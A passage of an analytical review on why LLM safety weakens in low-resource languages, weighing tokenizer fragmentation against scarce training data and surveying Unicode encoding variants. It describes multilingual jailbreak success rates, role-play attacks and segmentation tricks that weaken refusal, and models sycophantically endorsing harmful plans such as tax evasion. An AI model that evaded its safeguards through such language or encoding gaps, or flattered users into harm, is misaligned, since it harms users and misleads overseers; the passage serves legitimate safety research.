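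Oppong and colleagues' results conflict with those of Aziz and colleagues, who tested Amharic and Swahili in the same Llama and Qwen models. If harmful Amharic prompts scored no higher on average than harmless ones, a shared direction would have been unlikely to separate them so well. The prompts are a more likely reason for the conflict than the direction, which Aziz and colleagues derived from ten languages instead of English alone. Oppong and colleagues translated their harmful prompts from one English dataset, but took the harmless Twi prompts from a collection of translated sentences and the harmless Amharic, Hausa and Swahili prompts from two sets of instructions. The measured difference between harmful and harmless prompts therefore includes every other difference between the datasets, such as length, topic and whether the text is a question. These differences also vary by language,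 so a comparison with English won't cancel them out. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same prompts in every language, which makes their result more reliable.

The same flaw affects another finding. Native speakers had rewritten each literal translation to suit local culture, and the researchers compared the directions calculated from the two versions. The similarity was between 0.95 and 0.996, which they interpret as a sign that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't connect them to refusal. Both directions were calculated against the same harmless prompts, so they would be similar even if the models had understood neither version. Some of the rewritten prompts also barely differ from the literal translations. In a Swahili request for help with a fake bank account, only the word for "fake" changes, from *bandia* to *feki*.

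Oppong and colleagues estimated that the models had an average probability of about 1% of beginning an answer with one of several standard refusals. This measure must miss many real refusals. When Llama received the request about the bank account, for example, it declined in Swahili by saying that it was not able to open bank accounts, without an apology or any other stock phrase.

### How much do the models understand?

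A harm signal may seem weak because the model only partly understood the request. Aziz and colleagues also gave their three models a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in Amharic, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba. The models scored between 23.0% and 34.5%, and guessing would score 25%. The researchers don't report an English score, so we can't rule out that the way they ran the test lowered the results.

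Even so, Gemma 2 scored 23.1% on this test in Amharic and refused 72.7% of harmful Amharic requests, compared with 14.4% of harmless ones. Recognizing a dangerous request seems to take much less understanding than answering an exam question, perhaps because a few words such as "bomb" or "poison" are enough.

Qwen2.5 refused 4.4% of harmful Amharic requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals didn't distinguish between them. Native speakers who reviewed its answers for Oppong and colleagues described severe corruption of the Amharic script, and in one case the model answered in Chinese. Aziz and colleagues told their judge to count garbled or irrelevant answers as "not refused". Some of Qwen's apparent failures to refuse in Amharic are therefore probably nonsense, including some that remained after the researchers strengthened the refusal signal. *Minionese* has a similar weakness.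 Ifebi and colleagues excluded answers in the wrong language, but they would still count a fluent but irrelevant Yoruba answer as a successful attack.

It is hard to tell from a single answer what a model has understood. Oppong and colleagues report that Mistral agreed, in Swahili, to find a buyer for stolen goods. They present this as clear evidence that the model understood the request and still didn't refuse, but the comment under the same answer in their appendix describes the model's understanding as limited.

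### What these studies leave open about tokens

None of these studies reports how many tokens its prompts took in any language, so although they can help show where refusal fails, they can't show whether fragmentation is the cause.

Only Oppong and colleagues discuss the problem at any length. They warn that heavy fragmentation of Amharic probably distorts the activations before any refusal mechanism acts. That is plausible, but in their own results Amharic does not consistently score worse than Hausa, which uses Latin letters. Amharic retains slightly more of the English signal than Hausa in Mistral and less in Llama and Qwen.

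The harm signal might also form in a later layer when a language is fragmented, because models need more layers to combine a word from many pieces. Researchers who record every language at the same layer would then underestimate the signal. In Ivanova's results, the best layer was later than the standard layer for Bashkir and earlier for Tajik, but neither shift can be related to fragmentation without token counts.

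The choice of which token to record from raises a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues found the clearest harm signal at the last token of the request. In English that token is usually a whole word or a punctuation mark. In Khmer or Amharic it may be the final byte of a letter, where the model has to combine the pieces of the last word while also representing the meaning of the whole request. None of the multilingual studies compared the same request in the same language with its last word split into more or fewer tokens.

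## Does token count itself weaken safety, or does scarce training data?

Languages that need many tokens tend to have worse safety results, but most of them also have little training text. Scarce text would weaken refusal even if the extra tokens did no harm, so the correlation between token count and unsafe answers isn't enough to tell which one is responsible. Yoruba has little training text even though it uses the Latin script, while Hindi has more even though it uses Devanagari. In such cases, refusal follows the amount of training text much more closely than the script. Fragmentation could still have a smaller effect of its own.

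### How scarce text creates a correlation

When a developer has little Khmer text, the tokenizer learns few Khmer merges and the model is trained on little Khmer. The safety data probably contains no Khmer either. The missing merges raise the token count, while the model's weak Khmer and the gap in its safety data make refusal less reliable. Refusal would still suffer if every Khmer word were a single token. Scarce data is therefore a confounder in comparisons across languages, because it makes token counts and unsafe answers rise together even if neither affects the other.

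A partial correlation corrects for a confounder. Here it estimates how closely fertility and unsafe answers would be related among languages with the same amount of text. Suppose a study of 38 languages finds these correlations:

| Quantities | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Fertility and unsafe answers | 0.6 |
| Training text and unsafe answers | −0.7 |
| Fertility and training text | −0.8 |

If fertility were related to unsafe answers only because both depend on training text, their correlation would be −0.7 × −0.8 = 0.56. The invented study found 0.6, which leaves 0.04, and the formula rescales that remainder:

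partial correlation = (0.6 − 0.56) ÷ √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.8²)) = 0.04 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 0.09

Fertility alone seemed to account for 36% of the variation in unsafe answers (a correlation of 0.6, squared). Among languages with equal amounts of training text, it accounts for less than 1%. Among languages with equal fertility, the correlation between the amount of training text and unsafe answers is −0.46.

With only 38 languages, the 95% confidence interval for the partial correlation runs from about −0.24 to 0.41. That range includes effects large enough to matter, so the result wouldn't prove that fragmentation is harmless.

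The result also depends on how well researchers can measure the amount of training text. The usual proxy is a language's share of Common Crawl. If noise in that proxy shrinks both of its correlations by a fifth, to −0.56 and −0.64, the formula gives 0.38 instead of 0.09. Fragmentation would then look important only because the proxy missed some of the differences in data.

Many studies don't correct for the amount of training data. Lundin and colleagues, for example, related accuracy in African languages to fertility alone. Comparing models within a single language doesn't remove the problem. *LAMB* (2026), a paper on a language model for Latin, compares models with 12 tokenizers and finds a correlation of −0.94 between fertility and accuracy in labeling parts of speech. The paper attributes this partly to overlap between training corpora, since a tokenizer that suits Latin usually belongs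 to a model trained on a lot of Latin. The LAMB model, which was trained on a different corpus from its tokenizer, has the highest fertility of the Latin-specific models and still scores highest among them.

### A study that blames the tokenizer

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah et al., June 2026) makes the most direct claim that fragmentation weakens safety. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong or plan something harmful. The researchers tested six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages. They wrote 150 prompts on each of 33 topics, from diet to illegal activities, and machine-translated them.

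Each prompt states an opinion or a plan and invites agreement. In one example, the user wants to evade taxes through an offshore shell company and asks whether taxation isn't basically theft. The researchers give the model two fixed replies, one that agrees with the user and one that refuses or disagrees, and calculate the probability it assigns to each. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply is more probable. Because the model doesn't write its own answers, the researchers don't have to interpret garbled text. The fixed replies are all fluent, or at least machine-translated.

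The researchers sorted the languages into 19 high-resource, 14 low-resource and five they call "zero-shot" because instruction training rarely includes them. The zero-shot languages are Khmer, Lao, Burmese, Odia and Assamese.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse, 8 billion | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
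| Mistral, 7 billion | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

All six models agreed with users more often in the zero-shot languages than in the high-resource ones. The increase was about the same for harmless and dangerous topics. In Mistral it was 29.0 percentage points for neutral topics and 28.8 for safety-critical ones such as illegal activities and revenge.

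Shah and colleagues attribute much of this to fertility, which correlated strongly with sycophancy in the general-purpose models. In their account, the model represents the meaning of heavily split text poorly, so the refusals it learned in safety training don't trigger and it agrees instead. They cite Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M as causal evidence, since both have almost the same sycophancy rate in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. They credit tokenizers built for Indian scripts; 11 of the 14 low-resource languages are South Asian. In Khmer and Lao, they argue, fertility rises sharply again and sycophancy returns.

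Sarvam-M doesn't support this argument, because it reuses Mistral's Tekken tokenizer instead of a purpose-built one. Its good results more likely come from Sarvam's training on Indian languages, and the paper itself gives that explanation elsewhere, calling training data coverage "the operative variable". Gemma 3 does have a large multilingual vocabulary, but it also differs from the other models in size, training text and safety training.

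Comparing models doesn't favor the tokenizer explanation either. Llama 3.1 had the smallest increase from high-resource to zero-shot languages, 11.1 points against 13.1 for Gemma 3, even though Gemma's tokenizer is generally much better with rare scripts. For Amharic, which the study didn't include, Llama 3.1 needs nearly four times as many tokens as Gemma 3.

### Script, tiers and fertility in the study's statistics

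Shah and colleagues used a regression to test what predicts each language's sycophancy rate. The three resource tiers alone explained between 32% and 72% of the variation, depending on the model. Adding language family and script raised this to between 61% and 91%. Languages written in Khmer, Lao and Burmese scripts had higher rates than their tier alone would predict, while those written in Latin and Devanagari had lower rates.

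Some of that improvement would occur even if script had no effect. The 38 languages use 18 scripts, and 13 of those scripts are each used by only one language in the study. A term for the Khmer script applies only to Khmer, so it absorbs anything unusual about Khmer, including its amount of data or the quality of its translations. With a term for every script and family, the regression would have nearly 30 terms for 38 languages.

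The regression also omits fertility and the amount of text. Tiers are a coarse substitute for the amount of text. Shah and colleagues put Thai and Hebrew in the top tier and Hindi in the middle one, while Aziz and colleagues, who sort languages by their share of Common Crawl, put all three in the same tier. Fertility appears only in separate correlations that don't control for data.

Those correlations have a further weakness. The study measures fertility as tokens per space-separated word, but six of its languages don't put spaces between words, so any tokenizer would give them extremely high fertility. Khmer, Lao and Burmese, which are three of the five zero-shot languages, also have high sycophancy rates, which would strengthen the correlation. Thai, Chinese and Japanese have lower rates, which would weaken it. The researchers used rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme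 values, but the ranks of these six languages still reflect spacing as much as fragmentation.

### What a forced choice measures in Khmer

A model that could not understand the replies would choose between them roughly at random and agree about half of the time. Aya, Mistral and Sarvam-M came close to that level in the zero-shot languages, agreeing 55 to 57% of the time. Agreement also increased similarly for harmless and dangerous topics, which fits a loss of understanding, since that would affect a question about diet as much as one about tax evasion. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 stayed well below 50%, so they still seem to distinguish the replies.

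Random choice can't explain every result, because several models agreed with more than 70% of the safety-critical prompts in languages such as Khmer and Lao. The scoring method might. A longer reply is always less probable than its own beginning, so the researchers divided each reply's total log-probability by its number of tokens. This usually makes replies of different lengths easier to compare, but the result then depends on how the tokenizer splits them. Here is an invented example in which a second tokenizer breaks both replies into bytes, and the extra bytes are so predictable that they don't change the totals:

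| | Agreeing reply | Refusing reply |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −24 | −30 |
| Tokens, first tokenizer | 8 | 12 |
| Average per token | −3.00 | −2.50 |
| Tokens, second tokenizer | 40 | 40 |
| Average per token | −0.60 | −0.75 |

The reply with the higher average counts as the model's choice, so the model counts as refusing with the first tokenizer and agreeing with the second, even though it gives each reply the same probability in both cases. If fragmentation lengthened both replies by the same factor, the choice wouldn't change. It can change only when one reply fragments more than the other, which can raise or lower the measured refusal rate.

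The wording of the replies could push the score towards agreement. In the English examples that Shah and colleagues give, the agreeing reply starts with "Yes" and tends to repeat the user's phrases. For instance, when a user praises "strict authoritarian governments" over "messy democracies", the agreeing reply uses both phrases and the other uses neither. A model can predict a repeated phrase by copying it, without understanding it. When a tokenizer splits the phrase into dozens of bytes, nearly all of them become easy to predict after the first few, which raises the reply's average probability per token. High token counts could then produce high sycophancy scores without making the model any more willing to help with a crime. This is only a possibility, but the researchers could check it by comparing total probabilities, or averages per character, for the same replies.

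Translation also differed between the tiers. The researchers used one translation model, NLLB, for 13 languages, all of them low-resource or zero-shot, and two other models for the rest. Two fluent speakers checked the translations in each language and agreed with each other 90% of the time, but that rate doesn't measure how good the translations were.

The main finding still holds, since models clearly handle these prompts worse in Khmer, Lao and Burmese than in Spanish. But the paper's conclusion that an inefficient tokenizer permanently limits a language's safety goes far beyond its evidence. The retraining experiment by Deng and colleagues also counts against that conclusion, because it more than halved ChatGPT's unsafe answers outside English without changing the tokenizer.

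### A regression with both fertility and data

No study described so far includes both fertility and the amount of training data in the same regression for refusal or sycophancy. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri counted tokens per word, but with two tokenizers that none of their tested models uses. The closest analysis, in an appendix to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026), concerns a related pattern in a model's activations.

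The "assistant axis" is a direction in Qwen3-32B's activations that separates the model's normal persona from other characters. It is the model's average activation when answering ordinary questions as itself, minus its average when playing roles such as a hacker, a genie or a soldier. The axis was calculated separately in 31 languages. It is relevant to safety because some attacks work by asking the model to play an immoral character. Under one such attack in nine languages, the model gave useful help with 51.1% of harmful requests. Moving its activations towards the assistant end of the axis lowered this to 22.9%, and moving them the other way raised it to 57.7%.

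The axis resembled the English one more closely in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl, and it was also longer, meaning that the normal persona and the roles were further apart. Both properties were weaker in languages with more tokens per character. The researchers then put both possible causes into one regression for each property. The standardized coefficients show how much each cause contributes when the other stays fixed:

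| Property of the axis | Common Crawl share | Tokens per character |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.758 (p < 0.001) | not significant (p = 0.544) |
| Similarity to English | 0.485 (p = 0.002) | −0.429 (p = 0.005) |

Training data accounts for the pattern in length, and token count adds nothing detectable. Token count does remain associated with similarity, almost as strongly as training data is. This association is the best statistical evidence here that fragmentation might itself affect something close to safety.

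This evidence isn't very strong, though. Yoo and colleagues warn that Common Crawl is only a proxy for Qwen3's training data, so token count could reflect differences in data that the proxy misses. Tokens per character is also a misleading measure for Chinese, because one Chinese character expresses about as much as three English letters. Chinese has a large amount of text, yet its axis is unusually dissimilar to the English one (0.62, where 1 is identical), so it probably strengthens the apparent effect of fragmentation. The researchers repeated the analysis with tokens per word in the 26 languages that use spaces, which excludes Chinese. Adding tokens per word lowered the coefficient for data from 0.828 to 0.649, so it still explained some of what data had seemed to explain.

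Swahili had the least similar axis, at 0.38. It uses the Latin script, so a large difference doesn't require a rare script.

### Refusal rates sorted by script

Published refusal rates are more informative when languages with similar amounts of data are grouped by script. *Minionese* (Ifebi et al.) reports the clearest contrast, with Llama 3.1 answering 97 to 100% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, Scottish Gaelic and Zulu, but 15% in Hindi. If an unfamiliar script were the main cause of harmful answers, Hindi should have had the highest rate of the four, because the other three languages use Latin letters.

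Languages written in the Latin alphabet don't always have low token counts, but measured token premiums allow a rough comparison for Qwen2.5. Its tokenizer uses 4.43 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English. For Scottish Gaelic, Mehta and colleagues measured a premium of about 2.4 with Qwen3, which has the same vocabulary. Yet Qwen2.5 answered 90% of the harmful prompts in Scottish Gaelic, while in tests by Aziz and colleagues it refused 66.3% of the harmful prompts in Hindi. The two studies used different prompts and judges, but that could hardly explain such a large difference.

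The 23 languages that Aziz and colleagues tested allow a broader comparison. These are averages of their refusal rates for harmful requests, with the number of languages in brackets:

| Data and script | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource, Latin (7) | 86.8% | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| High-resource, other scripts (3) | 82.8% | 92.0% | 75.3% |
| Medium-resource, other scripts (7) | 74.4% | 92.5% | 69.8% |
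| Low-resource, Latin (2) | 33.2% | 76.4% | 29.7% |
| Low-resource, other scripts (4) | 26.6% | 67.2% | 33.9% |

Among the low-resource languages, script makes a difference of less than ten points, and in Llama 3.1 the Latin-script languages do slightly worse. The difference between medium- and low-resource languages is much larger. On average, the models refused harmful requests far more often in Arabic, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Korean, Persian and Thai, which all use non-Latin scripts, than in Latin-script Swahili and Yoruba.

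Even the small advantage for Latin script in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 may not be real, because both models also refused many harmless requests in Yoruba. Subtracting the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for harmful ones gives Qwen2.5 8.8 points in the low-resource Latin-script languages (Swahili and Yoruba) and 18.5 in the languages with rare scripts (Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala). The figures are 60.7 and 59.9 for Gemma 2, and 24.4 and 27.7 for Llama 3.1. By this measure, the rare-script languages do about as well as the Latin-script ones or better. But the Latin-script group has only two languages, so adding one more could change its averages considerably.

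Fragmentation could have some effect within the medium-resource group. Qwen2.5 refused 81.5% of harmful requests in Thai, where its token premium is 2.36, and 66.3% in Hindi, where it is 4.43. Greek fits this pattern less well, because Qwen2.5 refused 76.6% of the Greek requests even though Greek takes more than four times as many tokens per word as English in Qwen's vocabulary. The languages in this group also range from 0.1% to 1% of Common Crawl, so one could have ten times as much text as another.

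How researchers score the answers can affect the results more than all of these differences. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 50 harmful requests in low-resource languages on each of three models. A scorer that looks for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the attacks as successful, a fine-tuned scorer counted 62.7%, and a third scorer counted 2.7%. The researchers read the 50 answers from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. *Minionese* would also count such answers as successes, so its rates near 100% may include many answers that would not help anyone commit a crime.

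Some newer models show no loss of safety in Indian scripts. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) describes tests in which models received harmful tasks over several turns and could use software tools. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences between languages, and Qwen3-Next was less likely to carry out the tasks in Hindi and Telugu than in English. Qwen3-Next's lower rate might partly reflect trouble using the tools in those languages. Still, if high token counts reliably weakened refusal, the effect would likely appear in Hindi and Telugu.

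### Experiments that could separate the causes

Sorting languages by script can't fully remove the differences between them, so a decisive experiment has to keep the content and training constant and change only how the tokenizer splits the text. The splits alone could affect safety, since Li, Wu and Liu (2026) found in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* that refusal can weaken when only the segmentation of a text changes. But those splits were unfamiliar to the models, unlike the usual splits of Khmer.

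One approach uses languages written in two scripts. Serbian speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and a program can convert one into the other almost letter by letter. Researchers could send the same harmful and harmless requests in both scripts and compare refusal rates. With many tokenizers, the token counts would probably be similar, as they are for Bulgarian and Croatian in Ovcharov's measurements, so the comparison would test whether script matters when token count hardly changes. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 seem to split Cyrillic more heavily, so they should give a larger difference in token count.

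Punjabi's two scripts differ more than Serbian's. Most speakers in India write the language in Gurmukhi, which no other major language uses, and those in Pakistan write it in Shahmukhi, a form of the Arabic script that shares most of its letters with Urdu. Conversion is less exact than in Serbian because Shahmukhi usually leaves out short vowels and formal vocabulary differs between the two countries. Native speakers would need to check that both versions of each request mean the same thing.

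Even when a language has two scripts, a model's training data may not be equal across them. A model may have read far more Punjabi in one script than in the other, and any Punjabi safety data may be in only one of them. Researchers could partly control for this by comparing models whose tokenizers favor different scripts. For example, Qwen2.5 needs more tokens for Kashmiri in Devanagari than in Arabic script, while Sarvam-1 needs far fewer. If token count determines how well a model refuses, Qwen2.5 should do worse in Devanagari and Sarvam-1 in Arabic script. If the cause is instead that one script has more Kashmiri text on the web, both models should do better in that script. However, Sarvam may have collected more text in the script its tokenizer favors, and both models might understand too little Kashmiri for the test to work.

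Training models that differ only in their tokenizer gives researchers more control. To separate tokens from data, they would need at least four models, combining two tokenizers with two amounts of Khmer text. All four would get the same English text and the same safety training. The refusal rates for harmful Khmer requests might look like this:

| Tokens needed for Khmer | Little Khmer text | Much Khmer text |
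|---|---|---|
| 8 times as many as English | 30% | 75% |
| 2 times as many as English | 40% | 80% |

In this hypothetical result, quadrupling the token count lowers safety by 10 points when Khmer text is scarce and by 5 when it is plentiful, while adding Khmer text raises safety by 40 to 45 points. Both would affect safety, but the amount of training data would matter much more. Different results could show the opposite, or that better tokenization helps only after the model has trained on enough Khmer to benefit from it.

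The researchers would have to match the training text by content rather than token count. A billion tokens of Khmer hold four times as much content with the second tokenizer as with the first, so equal token budgets would reintroduce the difference in data. Matching by content creates a smaller problem, because the model with the worse tokenizer then uses four times as much computation on the same Khmer text. Running the experiment once with matched content and once with matched token counts would show whether the extra computation affects the result.

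*TokEval* shows that training such sets of models is feasible, and it gives evidence that more tokens are not always worse. It measured how well its models predicted text in 215 languages, 184 of which were absent from the training data of both the models and the tokenizers. Models whose tokenizers had higher fertility tended to predict the text better (ρ = −0.57 between fertility and prediction error). Limiting a tokenizer's training text to six high-resource languages instead of 30 also reduced the error. Single bytes are probably better trained than rare merges, so fragmentation may be the lesser problem for a language the model has hardly seen.

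These models were tested on predicting text, not on refusing harmful requests. A safety experiment would need models large enough to follow instructions in Khmer, and it would have to test harmless requests and basic comprehension as well as harmful requests. Otherwise, a better tokenizer could appear to have made a model safer when the model was just refusing everything or answering with nonsense.

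## Does the same text in a different encoding get the same protection?

Two people can type the same Persian or Burmese sentence and see the same letters, but send a model different code points because their keyboards, fonts or software differ. Many tokenizers turn the two versions into different tokens. Models answer questions less accurately when the code points are unusual, and Facebook reported that a second encoding of Burmese made harmful posts harder to detect. None of this evidence measures how often a chatbot refuses.

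### Composed and decomposed text

Unicode often allows more than one code point sequence for the same character. The Korean syllable 한 (*han*) can be a single code point or three, one each for *h*, *a* and *n*:

| Form | Code points | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Composed (NFC) | D55C | ED 95 9C |
| Decomposed (NFD) | 1112, 1161, 11AB | E1 84 92, E1 85 A1, E1 86 AB |

Korean text should look identical in composed and decomposed form. Korean keyboards normally produce the composed form, but Apple's older Mac file system stored file names in decomposed form. A title copied from a file name could therefore take nine bytes per syllable instead of three.

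For Korean, the conversion is simple arithmetic. Unicode numbers 19 initial consonants, 21 vowels and 28 endings (27 consonants or nothing) from zero, and lists all 19 × 21 × 28 = 11,172 syllables in order, starting at 44,032. In 한, *h* is 18, *a* is 0 and the final *n* is 4:

44,032 + (18 × 21 + 0) × 28 + 4 = 54,620, or D55C in hexadecimal

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) sets out the general procedure. A program first splits every character that has a decomposition, then puts any marks on a letter into a fixed order. The result is NFD. To get NFC, the program then joins each sequence for which Unicode has a composed character. For example, the Yoruba vowel ọ́ has both a dot and an accent. Unicode has code points for ọ and for ó but none for the combination, so software may encode the vowel as ọ plus an accent or as ó plus a dot. In NFC, both become ọ plus an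 accent.

For some Indian letters, NFC produces the longer form. The Hindi letter क़ (*qa*) is क with a dot underneath, and it has its own code point, U+0958. Unicode excludes this letter from the joining step, so NFC replaces it with two code points and its three bytes become six. The same happens to the Bengali letters ড়, ঢ় and য়, and to two letters in Odia. Martin (2025) explains on the Unicode mailing list that experts preferred the decomposed forms for Devanagari. The exclusions date from 2001, and the Unicode Consortium keeps them because already normalized text has to stay unchanged in later versions.

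Even carefully edited data can mix the two forms. In *Don't Touch My Diacritics*, Gorman and Pinter (2024) found both encodings of the Hindi word for "flood" in one collection of grammatically annotated sentences. When they trained a program that analyses sentence structure on normalized text instead of the original, its score rose slightly, from 87.09 to 87.38, without any new data. They describe the normalization as joining the dot to its letter, although by Unicode's rules it must have separated them. The direction hardly matters, because either way the word gets a single encoding.

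### Variants that normalization leaves apart

Normalization unifies only sequences that Unicode defines as equivalent. Many variants that ordinary writers produce fall outside that definition:

| Text | First version | Second version | Does NFC unify them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean 한, composed or decomposed | 3 bytes | 9 bytes | yes |
| Hindi क़, composed or decomposed | 3 bytes | 6 bytes | yes |
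| Malayalam ൻ, newer or older encoding | 3 bytes | 9 bytes | no |
| Khmer ខ្ញុំ ("I"), last two marks in either order | 15 bytes | 15 bytes | no |
| Persian or Arabic *yeh* | 2 bytes | 2 bytes | no |
| Burmese မြန်မာ ("Myanmar"), Unicode or Zawgyi | 18 bytes | 18 bytes | no |
| Hindi हिन्दी ("Hindi"), Unicode or the font Kruti Dev | 18 bytes | 5 bytes | no |

The Malayalam letter ൻ is a chillu, a letter that stands for a consonant without a vowel. Until 2008, writers encoded it as an ordinary *n*, a sign that removes the vowel, and an invisible character called a zero-width joiner. Unicode then gave the chillu letters their own code points but didn't make the old and new versions equivalent, so the same letter is still encoded differently in text from before and after the change.

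The same Khmer word can be encoded with its marks in different orders. Unicode gives each mark a number called a combining class, and normalization reorders only marks whose class isn't zero. Khmer vowel signs all have class zero, so they stay in the order the writer typed them. Many fonts draw the two marks at the end of ខ្ញុំ the same way in either order, so the writer has no reason to correct the order.

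Persian and Arabic use different code points for the letters *yeh* and *kaf*. The two versions of *yeh* look the same inside a word, but at the end of a word the Arabic one normally has two dots and the Persian one has none. People who type Persian on an Arabic keyboard get the Arabic letters. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that Persian text collections mix the Arabic and Persian versions, and that standardizing them can improve language models and translation. Spacing also varies, since the standard spelling of *mi-ravam* ("I go") has an invisible character between its two parts, but people often handle the gap differently in informal writing.

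A converter needs extra rules for these letters. *Beyond Arabic* (2023) describes software that changes the Arabic *yeh* to the Persian one in Persian, Urdu, Kashmiri, Punjabi and Sorani Kurdish. The same rule would be wrong for some other languages. A table in *Graphemic Normalization of the Perso-Arabic Script* (2022) lists the Persian *yeh* for Urdu and Sorani Kurdish but not for Sindhi or Uyghur. Software therefore has to identify the language before correcting the letters.

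Legacy fonts cause the largest differences. Before Unicode was widely available, Indian publishers used fonts such as Kruti Dev, which draw Devanagari shapes in place of Latin letters. In Kruti Dev, the word हिन्दी is stored as "fgUnh". A tokenizer receives only those five Latin letters, which probably take fewer tokens than the Unicode version in many vocabularies. The lower token count doesn't help if the model can't connect the letters with the Hindi word.

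### Which tokenizers normalize their input?

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, list the normalization settings of 14 tokenizers. These are some of them:

| Normalization | Tokenizers | What it changes or loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Tekken | Loses nothing, but equivalent sequences can get different tokens |
| NFC | Qwen3, Aya | Loses the writer's choice between equivalent sequences and splits some Indian letters |
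| NFKC | XGLM | Does the same as NFC and also removes formatting such as superscripts |
| NFD | TokenMonster | Splits composed characters, including Korean syllables |

NFKC is a stronger version of NFC that also merges characters with related meanings but different appearances. For example, it turns x² into x2. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying it blindly. A model whose tokenizer uses NFKC can't reproduce such formatting.

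The program used to build a tokenizer doesn't determine whether the tokenizer normalizes text. *SentencePiece* (2018) introduced a widely used program that applies NFKC by default. According to the program's documentation, *Use custom normalization rule*, the current default is a slightly modified version of NFKC, and developers can turn it off. The finished tokenizer file contains the chosen rule. XGLM and Gemma 2 both split text using SentencePiece's method, but only XGLM normalizes its input.

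Without normalization, a vocabulary can contain two tokens that both display as é, each with its own vector. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* points out that the letters-only rules that split Nepali words at their vowel signs also separate an *e* from a combining accent. Decomposed Korean avoids that problem because Unicode classes its parts as letters, but a tokenizer trained mostly on composed Korean will have few merges for those parts.

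Developers also have reasons not to normalize. The conversion is usually irreversible, so a program can't recover exactly what the user typed. Preprocessing can also remove characters that a language needs. Gorman and Pinter report that the vocabulary of Google's mT5 lacks two invisible joining characters used in Malayalam, Telugu, Marathi and Sinhala. They suspect that excessive cleaning removed them from the training text. The older Malayalam chillu letters depend on one of these characters.

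The effect of normalization on average token counts can be small. In *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* (2025), normalizing text in 17 languages lowered fertility from 1.695 to 1.663 tokens per word, about 2%. *The African Language Tax* suggests that inconsistent normalization could double the token count in scripts with many marks, and lists Ge'ez and Arabic as scripts to check. But Ge'ez letters have no decomposed form in Unicode, so ordinary Amharic text should take the same number of tokens in NFC and NFD.

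### Persian typed on an Arabic keyboard

Altıntaş and colleagues also measured how variants affect accuracy. They trained 14 models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture, mix of training data and starting values, but each with a different tokenizer. Native speakers translated 40 easy multiple-choice questions and rewrote them as real users might type them.

When the Persian questions contained text as typed on an Arabic keyboard, the models lost an average of 43% of their original accuracy. The model with Llama 3.2's tokenizer had answered 75% of the ordinary Persian questions correctly. A loss of 53% would leave it at about 35%, while guessing would give about 25%. Results for seven of the tokenizers show that normalization didn't prevent the loss:

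| Tokenizer | Normalization | Tokens per Persian word | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | NFD | 7.74 | 25% |
| GPT-2 | none | 4.91 | 32% |
| XGLM | NFKC | 1.36 | 41% |
| GPT-4o | none | 1.93 | 43% |
| Qwen3 | NFC | 2.45 | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 | none | 1.94 | 53% |
| Aya | NFC | 1.85 | 55% |

This is expected under Unicode's rules, since no standard form converts the Arabic letters to the Persian ones. Normalization does help with variants the rules cover. On English questions written with decorative Unicode characters, XGLM lost 11% of its accuracy, while the other 13 models lost between 51% and 61%.

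Heavier fragmentation was associated with smaller losses in the keyboard test. Losses averaged 35% for the five tokenizers that use more than four tokens per Persian word and 47% for the other nine. A tentative explanation is that changing one letter replaces the whole token when a word is a single token, but leaves most tokens intact when the word is already split into small pieces. However, the test is based on only 40 questions, and Altıntaş and colleagues found no significant correlation between measures such as fertility and results on their benchmark as a whole.

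Some of the loss may also come from real misspellings. A standard Arabic keyboard has no keys for four Persian letters, پ, چ, ژ and گ, so writers have to replace them with letters that look different. The result therefore probably overstates the effect of *yeh* and *kaf* alone.

These are small test models, not the commercial products whose tokenizers they use, but size may not make much difference. Models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters had average losses of 26%, 26% and 22% across all kinds of variation. Larger commercial-scale models, trained for much longer, did only modestly better.

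A model can learn an unusual encoding if its training text uses it consistently. Jang, Arnett and Blevins (2026), in *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?*, trained small models from scratch on the same text in up to a dozen encodings per language. Shorter encodings gave significantly better results in Korean and Chinese. In Tamil and Georgian, the choice of encoding made little difference, even when one was seven or eight times as long as another. The Persian models, by contrast, had learned from ordinary web text and then had to answer questions in a less familiar form.

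### Burmese in two encodings

For years, most people in Myanmar wrote Burmese in Zawgyi, a font with its own encoding. Frontier Myanmar's *Zawgyi to Unicode* traces its spread partly to the period after Cyclone Nargis, which struck in 2008, when people urgently needed information and telecommunications companies used whatever font was most convenient. Zawgyi uses the code points that Unicode reserves for Burmese but gives some of them different meanings. It also stores some marks in the order in which they appear on the page. These are the two encodings of မြန်မာ ("Myanmar"):

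| Encoding | Code points |
|---|---|
| Unicode | 1019, 103C, 1014, 103A, 1019, 102C |
| Zawgyi | 103B, 1019, 1014, 1039, 1019, 102C |

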